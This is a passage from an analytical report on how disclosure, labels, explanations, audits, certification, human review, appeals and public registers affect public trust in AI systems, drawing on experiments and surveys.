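Schilke and Reimann tried to explain the penalty in a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half of them saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a loading symbol. The average trust rating was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second. The gap is 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw only the loading symbol would be more trusting about 63% of the time.

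People told about ChatGPT also found the director's methods less typical, and thought him less committed to the job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first see the methods as unusual, which leads them to judge his commitment and authenticity more harshly. They measured all three at once, so the experiment can't establish that order. People especially expect a manager to put effort into a dismissal letter, so the penalty might be smaller for a delivery schedule.

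If unfamiliarity causes the penalty, it should shrink as AI becomes ordinary. The researchers, writing for the University of Arizona, say it is unclear whether this will happen. They found that frequent users also lost trust, which suggests it won't, although a frequent user may still think it odd for a boss to use a chatbot to help fire someone.

Schilke and Reimann suggest that governments could pair mandatory disclosure with strong enforcement and a campaign presenting AI use as normal. Enforcement would remove the advantage of hiding AI use. The campaign is harder to defend, because it would raise trust in careless users of AI as much as in careful ones.

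### Labels on news and images

Labels on published content seem to have smaller effects. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments published in 2022 under the heading "Disclosure Hurts Trust". *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a stronger test, a survey of 3,861 British adults recruited from randomly chosen addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like the BBC's website. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

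The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4% of the range. It slightly reduced people's interest in the policy but did not measurably change their support for it or their general worry about misinformation. The text was identical with and without the label, so none of the drop can reflect a difference in quality.

Half of the participants first read a short, neutral introduction to generative AI. The label's penalty was smaller for them, at about 0.08 points compared with 0.24 for the others, calculated from the researchers' figures. The researchers had expected the introduction to increase the penalty. This result is the best evidence here that unfamiliarity is part of the cause. The penalty may well be smaller now, because the survey ran in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

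Labels can also change what people believe about unlabeled content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in Europe and the United States. Twelve posts had AI-generated images and twelve had human-made ones. In each set, six posts made true claims and six made false ones. One group saw no labels, one saw labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't.

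| Image and claim | Effect of labels on people's judgement of the claim |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | Right more often |
| AI image, true claim | Right less often |
| Human-made image, false claim | Right less often |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear change |

Labels helped only slightly. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image about 85% of the time when the image was labeled and 82% when it wasn't. But labeling also made them more suspicious of true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of the claim, though it described only how the image was made. A false report of a flood, for example, can use a real photograph of an earlier one.

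To see whether labels helped overall, the researchers calculated how well each person could tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims the person believed, F is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims at the same rate scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a reader with no leaning towards belief or doubt, that is roughly a fall from judging 59% of claims correctly to 58%. The fall is tiny and only just statistically significant, but lawmakers who require labels to fight misinformation were hoping that people would judge claims more accurately.

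Warnings on disputed posts have a similar side effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research which found that when a site marks only some posts, readers believe the unmarked ones more, even after someone explains the policy to them. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. Most websites mix AI and human content, and many AI pictures on them will have lost their marks or never had any.

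A label that warns of possible deception may work better than one that mentions only AI. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them. However, to apply a warning, someone has to judge whether the post is misleading, which software can't determine from a watermark.

### When people learn how a system works

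*How Much Information?* (2016) reports an early experiment on explanations by René Kizilcec, set in an online course where students graded each other's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to correct for markers who were too harsh, too generous or unreliable. Kizilcec randomly gave 103 students one of three accounts of their grade and measured their trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6.

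| What students saw | Trust when the grade met expectations | Trust when it was worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade alone | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| The grade and an explanation of the adjustment | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| The same, plus the original grades and how each was adjusted | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed students trusted the system about as much as other students when they were given the explanation, but less when they were also given the extra figures. Students who got the grade they expected showed no clear response to either. Kizilcec suggests that people study an explanation closely only when a result surprises them. Students given the extra figures reported understanding the system less well than those given the explanation alone, so the figures may have confused them. The figures may also have drawn attention back to the bad grade.

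The students may also have had good reason to lose trust. Someone who sees that three classmates gave the same essay very different marks has learned that peer grading can be inconsistent.

The experiment doesn't prove that a moderate amount of transparency is best, though many designers cite it as proof. Its six groups averaged about 17 people. One of the four questions in the trust score asked how well students understood the grading, so an informative explanation could raise the score without changing anyone's trust. The explanation also told students that the adjustment corrected for bias, and an equally clear account of an unfair procedure might have lowered their trust.

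*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how transparency affects trust in algorithmic government decisions, using one scenario about a refused visa and another about suspected welfare fraud. The experiments separated access to the algorithm, which lets outsiders inspect it, from an explanation of its decision. Explanations had a stronger effect on trust than access did, and some of that effect extended to the official who made the decision. The results differed between scenarios, so an explanation that reassures a visa applicant may be less reassuring to someone accused of fraud.

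FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues again found that explanations raised trust. Unlike the original study, the replication found that access mattered too. Most citizens couldn't read an algorithm themselves, but they may feel reassured that experts can.

Larger experiments have since supported the main result. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise the public. In two experiments with representative samples of 717 and 1,005 people, they tested explanations of the procedure, the reasons for a recommendation, and how to get a particular result. All three kinds increased trust. In the first experiment, an explanation also made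 people more likely to follow the recommendation.

These results are compatible with the penalty for disclosing AI use because the studies made different comparisons. Schilke and Reimann compared a manager who used ChatGPT with one who appeared to have written the letter himself. The police experiments involved an algorithm in every case and varied only whether it came with an explanation. A tax office could therefore lose some trust by revealing that its chatbot is an AI system, then regain some by explaining the chatbot's answers. None of these studies measured whether the gain would make up for the loss.

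Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to a government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an office could gain trust by explaining even a bad system, which is worrying for anyone who wants trust to depend on the system's quality.

People may not know how to interpret a statement about a system's accuracy. In *Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025), seven people tried a simulated loan system and discussed its explanations. One asked, "Is an accuracy score of 85% even good?" Another thought it wasn't very high, and a third wanted the developers to raise it before putting the system into use. Someone else asked what it would mean if the system was very confident but its explanation was bad. The participants were friends and neighbours of the researcher, who warns against generalising from them.

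It was a sensible question, though, and readers can't answer it from the accuracy figure alone. If 85 of every 100 applicants would repay their loans, a program that approved everybody would also be right 85% of the time. The same figure would be impressive if only half would repay, because approving everybody would then be right just 50% of the time. A useful disclosure would compare the program's accuracy with that of a simple rule and, if possible, with that of human loan officers on the same applications.

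### Whether people reject the wrong answers

Even if people follow a system's answers as often as the system is right, that doesn't prove their trust is calibrated to its reliability. Suppose the tax chatbot is right 70% of the time, and people follow 90% of its answers. The office then publishes the accuracy figure, and people follow 70%. Because the two percentages now match, the office might announce that its disclosure had calibrated the public's trust.

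A test would need to identify which answers people had stopped following. The table covers 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the chatbot answers 70 correctly. Because there are only two possible answers, someone who rejects the chatbot's answer acts on the opposite one.

| What people do | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: follow 90, regardless of which are right | 63 | 27 | 66 |
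| After: follow 70, rejecting only wrong answers | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| After: follow 70, regardless of which are right | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| After: follow 70, rejecting only right answers | 40 | 30 | 40 |

If people became more sceptical of every answer, they would make 58 correct decisions instead of 66. Following the chatbot every time would give them 70. The disclosure helps only if they become better at telling which answers are wrong and rejecting those.

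An account of where the chatbot fails might help them do this, which an average accuracy figure cannot. Suppose employees ask 60 of the 100 questions and the chatbot gets 57 right, while self-employed people ask the other 40 and it gets only 13 right. If the office published those figures, employees could follow every answer and self-employed people could reject every one. Together they would make 84 correct decisions, following 57 right answers and rejecting 27 wrong ones. But they would follow only 60% of the answers, so a researcher who measured only reliance would record a larger fall in trust and might call the disclosure a failure.

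Explanations of single answers often don't help people in this way. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people completed tasks with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not these were correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model reached its prediction were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

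This makes the police experiments less encouraging. If any explanation makes people more likely to follow recommendations, it will probably make them follow some wrong ones too.

An explanation should be most useful when checking it is easier than answering the question. If the chatbot says only that it considered the taxpayer's occupation and the type of expense, she has nothing to check. If it links to the rule it applied, she may see that the rule covers companies and that she doesn't own one.

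Professionals may resist bad advice better, but they may also gain less from good advice. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found that police officers followed AI recommendations that confirmed what they already thought, rather than trusting all recommendations blindly. This will lead an officer with sound judgement to reject many of the system's errors, but it will also lead a prejudiced officer to reject recommendations that might have corrected the prejudice.

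### What one encounter leaves out

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and many asked people to imagine a situation, such as a manager's dismissal letter, in which they had nothing at stake. Kizilcec's students received real grades that counted towards a certificate, but Kizilcec measured their trust only once, on the page that showed the grade.

Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that they studied first encounters between people who are largely strangers. A taxpayer, however, has usually dealt with the tax office for years. She may not mind that it uses a chatbot if it has treated her fairly, but no explanation may be enough if it once lost her refund. Two readers in the news experiment said they cared more about who made the disclosure than what it contained.

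Testing readers in a single encounter also can't show how they respond once disclosures become routine. Prajod and colleagues told their readers to read each disclosure before the article, but six of the 40 missed at least one. Some of the others compared the long version to cookie notices, which people accept without reading. After many articles, both the loss of trust and any gain in understanding may disappear.

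Comparing disclosure with silence in a short experiment may also be misleading about the long term. The manager who says nothing about ChatGPT keeps his staff's trust because the experiment ends before anyone finds out. A real office that hides its use of AI could be found out in any year. If the chance of exposure is a constant 10% a year, the chance over ten years is about 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Disclosing early may therefore lose less trust overall, but an hour-long experiment measures only the initial loss.

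None of the experiments described here tested a training data summary, a safety framework or an audit report. An experiment that showed members of the public a system card for ten minutes would not measure any trust they gain or lose through the journalists and experts who read such documents.

The tax office could run a better test. It could add explanations to the chatbot in a randomly chosen half of its regions and compare those regions with the rest for two years. A questionnaire would show whether people said they trusted the chatbot more. The office would also need to check a sample of the chatbot's answers and record how often people acted on the right ones and the wrong ones. If explanations increased both rates by the same amount, they would have made the chatbot more persuasive without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

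## Choosing measures that earn trust

A city council that uses AI to pick benefit claims for fraud checks could publish a full account of the system and still leave a wrongly accused claimant with nowhere to complain. The council could also hire an auditor, have staff review each accusation or set up an appeals office. Any of these might make residents more trusting. The council should prefer measures that win more trust for a good system than for a bad one, because other measures would reassure residents whether or not the system deserved their trust.

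### What surveys find

The largest recent survey is KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), produced with the University of Melbourne. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and the share ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while AI use at work grew.

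Newer polls are no more favorable. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) found that 17% of Americans embraced the growing use of AI and 49% rejected it, while in China 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

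People disagree about whom to trust with AI. Respondents to KPMG's survey had the most confidence in universities and healthcare institutions. In advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to act in the public interest, and 58% in their own government. In emerging economies, the figures were 84% for big technology companies and 65% for government.

Trust in a government regulator may depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who lack confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, which explains the opposite shifts better than anything about AI does.

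### Why stated wishes are weak evidence

KPMG also asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system.

| Assurance | Share who would be more willing to trust |
|---|---|
| A right to keep one's data out of the system | 86% |
| Monitoring of accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Staff training in responsible use | 84% |
| A human who can correct or override the output | 84% |
| Laws or policies on responsible use | 84% |
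| International standards | 83% |
| Clear accountability when something goes wrong | 82% |
| Assurance by an independent third party | 74% |

The council can't set priorities from this list, because most people agreed with everything on it and didn't have to give anything up to do so. The experiment with news readers also showed that giving people what they say they want may not make them more trusting.

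Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Independent assurance came last in KPMG's list, but Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. Verasight asked what the law should require, and people can support mandatory audits without expecting to trust the systems that pass them.

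KPMG's report also includes a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor, with a weight of 0.62, combined the belief that current safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11 and perceived risks −0.08. The survey asked everyone at a single point in time, so the model does not show that better laws create trust. People who already like AI may simply assume that the safeguards work. Confidence in the organisations behind AI is also so similar to trust in AI that a strong link between them is unsurprising.

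Another pair of figures supports this doubt. Only 17% of people knew of any law or policy on AI in their country, yet 43% thought the existing safeguards were adequate, so at least 26% thought so without knowing of any such law or policy.

Distrust also does not keep people away from AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), which covers the same Pew survey, reports that 49% of adults use chatbots while 59% do not trust companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

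### Making people choose between rules

A choice experiment avoids the problem of people agreeing with everything. Researchers show each person two imaginary proposals and ask which one the person prefers. Because the researchers vary the proposals' features at random, they can estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposed rule favoured either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and was either national or international.

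Whether a proposal put safety or innovation first made the largest difference. People chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

These smaller preferences also varied by country. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The Chinese wanted national rules, Americans were undecided, and people in the other five countries favoured international rules. For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between government and firms.

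The experiment measured which rules people would choose, but people may choose a rule because they distrust AI and expect to keep distrusting it. The results do suggest that people care more about an overseer's purpose than about whether it is public or private.

### Certificates and audits

A certificate takes residents less effort to understand than a technical report does. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes three studies in which a simple certification label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that labels had a stronger effect when stakes were high. In interviews, people said labels could ease worries about privacy, but worries about how well a system performs were harder to settle.

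Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, published by the British government, is less encouraging about high-stakes uses. Knowing that a product had a certificate was enough to build trust for most participants, but not for uses that felt risky, such as self-driving cars, where many wanted to see other people use the product first. The two findings are compatible, since a label could raise trust most where people are most worried and still leave it too low.

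The finding that most people need no further information should worry the council. If residents trust a certificate without asking what it covers, a careless certifier will reassure them as much as a strict one. Participants wanted the certifier to be independent and expert, but few residents could judge whether it was.

There is similar evidence about audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of the leading AI companies, cites research from several industries showing that people find a company's claims more credible after an audit. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues presented 2,000 Americans with hypothetical election audits to test which features of an audit produce that confidence. How officials conducted the audit, including who ran it, mattered much more than what it found, unless it uncovered exceptionally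 large errors.

If residents judge AI audits in the same way, a well-run audit that finds that the council wrongly accuses 8% of claimants might reassure them almost as much as one that finds 1%. The council could set a maximum error rate in advance and promise to switch the system off if the auditor finds that the system exceeds it. Residents would then have some protection even if they ignored the audit result.

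### Human review and appeals

Most people say they want a human to be able to overrule AI, and an experiment partly supports this. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people in the UK to choose between imaginary systems for processing visas and parking permits. More human involvement tended to make a system more acceptable, but for parking permits people preferred officials to have limited discretion. An appeals process and greater accuracy also made systems more acceptable.

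Human review helps claimants only if reviewers catch mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, cites research by Ben Green, who argues that policies on human oversight often rest on untested assumptions about what reviewers can do. An official who has two minutes per case and sees the system's accusation first may approve nearly everything.

The council could test its reviewers by secretly adding 50 false accusations to their normal work. If the reviewers caught 45, the council could publish that figure, and claimants would have a reason to value the review. If they caught only 10, the council would know that its promise that "a human checks every decision" was misleading.

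An appeal is more useful to the person wrongly accused, and it also helps the council find mistakes in its system. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 claims in a year, and the council stops payment on all of them. If 200 claimants appeal and 80 win, the council has made at least 80 mistakes. There may be more among the other 800, because some of those claimants may have been too ill or frightened to appeal, or unaware that they could.

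To find out, the council could recheck 100 of those 800 cases at random. If 10 were wrong, it probably wrongly accused about 80 more people, although the sample is small enough that the true number could be from about 45 to 140. If it was 80, publishing only the appeals would reveal about half of the council's mistakes.

Researchers still know little about how people weigh such safeguards against one another. In *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, Gibbons (2025) registered a British choice experiment to estimate how much people would pay for different safeguards, but no results appear to be out yet.

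Some residents may have good reason to remain distrustful whatever the council does. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that trust is a relationship and that a certificate cannot give it to a system. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust a system that meets every formal standard. On this view, the council should involve claimants early and keep working with them, rather than ask for their trust after buying the software.

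*Public AI assurance*, by the British innovation charity Nesta, describes 36 workshops in which 281 members of the public and users of social care assessed two AI tools, one of them for social workers. Each tool got a label showing how confident the public was in it and which safeguards the public recommended. Both developers accepted every recommendation, though that result is less impressive if the recommendations were easy to accept.

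Companies left to themselves tend to involve people in AI development for commercial reasons. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with the accounts of 130 AI practitioners. The guidance recommended participation partly to give affected people more power, but in practice priorities such as value to customers and legal compliance drove most of it.

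### Public registers of government AI

A claimant can't challenge a system that she doesn't know exists. With a public register of the AI systems that government bodies use, she could at least find out that it exists. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies.

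The researchers counted the answers in standard fields, such as who developed each system. They then coded the information in the written descriptions about data and uncertainty, office procedures and training, and human judgement. One researcher did the first round of coding and the others discussed it, but they did not calculate how often coders agreed. They examined only the register, so they couldn't tell how well any system worked.

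About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and 44% were still in development. Nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Few explained how staff learned to use the system, and many did not mention the risk of error. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags travellers and goods, uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. Its entry contains almost nothing about what officers do when it flags someone or something.

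Some systems may be missing from the register. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used to process visas and permits, does not appear under that name, although it has attracted wide criticism. Canada's government has more than 200 departments and agencies, and the register doesn't show whether the absent ones use no AI or have not reported it.

Das and colleagues warn that a register may stabilise trust only superficially, and erode it over time, if people assume that no further scrutiny is needed. This is a prediction, as they did not survey anyone. It also seems unlikely that many people would trust a government more because of a register they have never seen. The risk to trust is greater if ministers can answer every complaint by pointing to the register.

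The case for registers is that they give journalists and campaigners a place to start. A reporter who knows the name of a system can request its contract, ask for its error rate and look for people it has affected. The Canadian study could point to Chinook's absence and the gaps in the border agency's entry only because the government had published a list. On present evidence, this is the better argument, but it depends on officials answering follow-up questions.

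Getting departments to fill in a register has been difficult elsewhere. Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form for describing such tools, compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. By January 2025 there were only 33 published records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government, of which about 5% were in the public algorithm register.

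Both figures are old, and neither shows who reads the entries. The Dutch figure is still more useful because the auditors counted the systems themselves. Without a similar count for Britain, nobody can tell whether its 33 records covered most of its tools or a small fraction.

*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that transparency is meaningful only if people can understand the information and act on it. By that standard, each entry should explain how staff review the output and how to contest a decision, and should link to an assessment of the system's risks. Canada already requires departments to publish such assessments for automated decision systems, but a study cited by Das and colleagues found them for only 4% of 303 automated tools. A stricter rule would prohibit departments from using a system until its entry was complete.

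### Reporting, investigation and repair in aviation

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) drew lessons for AI from audits in finance, health and environmental protection, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make algorithms accountable. Accountability may also require follow-up like that in aviation, where a report can lead to an investigation and then to a compulsory repair.

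Suppose an American pilot misreads a sign and taxis onto a runway in use. She can report it in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes her name and can warn others about the sign. If she reports within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally won't punish her for an honest mistake. If two planes collide, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates. It has a legal right to the wreckage and the records, and it publishes the probable cause. The FAA can then forbid airlines to fly that type of plane until they fix the fault.

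A passenger who has never read an accident report can reasonably rely on this system if officials act in time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued instructions for pilots but let the planes keep flying. Regulators grounded them only after another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

Parts of this would suit AI. A legal right of entry would have spared the researchers who investigated the July breach at OpenAI from negotiating which subjects they could examine. But several conditions that make the aviation system work are missing:

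- Everyone notices a plane crash, but a claimant may never learn that AI played a part in the accusation against her.
- A pilot has a licence to protect, so a promise of leniency encourages her to report. An AI engineer has no licence, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement.
- Investigators can trace a crash to a cracked part and have airlines inspect the same part on other planes. Nobody can reliably find the part of a neural network that caused a false accusation, and retraining the model may introduce new errors.
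- Pilots share their passengers' danger, while the council's staff lose nothing when the system wrongly accuses someone.

The council could still link reports to repairs by treating each successful appeal as an incident report. Suppose a claimant wins because the system counted her student loan as income. The council could search for everyone else with a student loan, correct their cases and repay them, whether or not they had appealed. It could then publish how many people it had repaid and how long they had waited.

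### Comparing the measures

The table rates each measure for a public body like the council. The last column includes only evidence that a measure has improved an organisation's conduct or helped people to trust the right systems, so a rise in trust alone doesn't count. Empty cells mean that such evidence is missing.

| Measure | Feasibility | Can outsiders check it? | Evidence that it builds deserved trust |
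|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by an assigned auditor | Medium; qualified auditors are scarce | Partly, by repeating some of the tests | Moderate, but from outside AI: auditors of Indian factories became more truthful and pollution fell |
| Regulation with fines | Medium; needs expert staff | Yes, if the regulator publishes its decisions | Limited: more developers published training data summaries once European fines were possible |
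| Appeals and correction | High for decisions about individuals | Yes, from appeal results and rechecks of other cases | |
| Human review | High, but takes staff time | Yes, with planted errors | |
| Certification label | High for simple products; low without an agreed standard | Only if the certifier publishes its tests | |
| Public register | High | Entries, yes; omissions, only with a separate count | |
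| Incident reports tied to investigation and repair | Low until investigators have legal powers | Yes, if investigators publish their findings | |
| Public panels | High on a small scale | Partly, by comparing recommendations with the product | |
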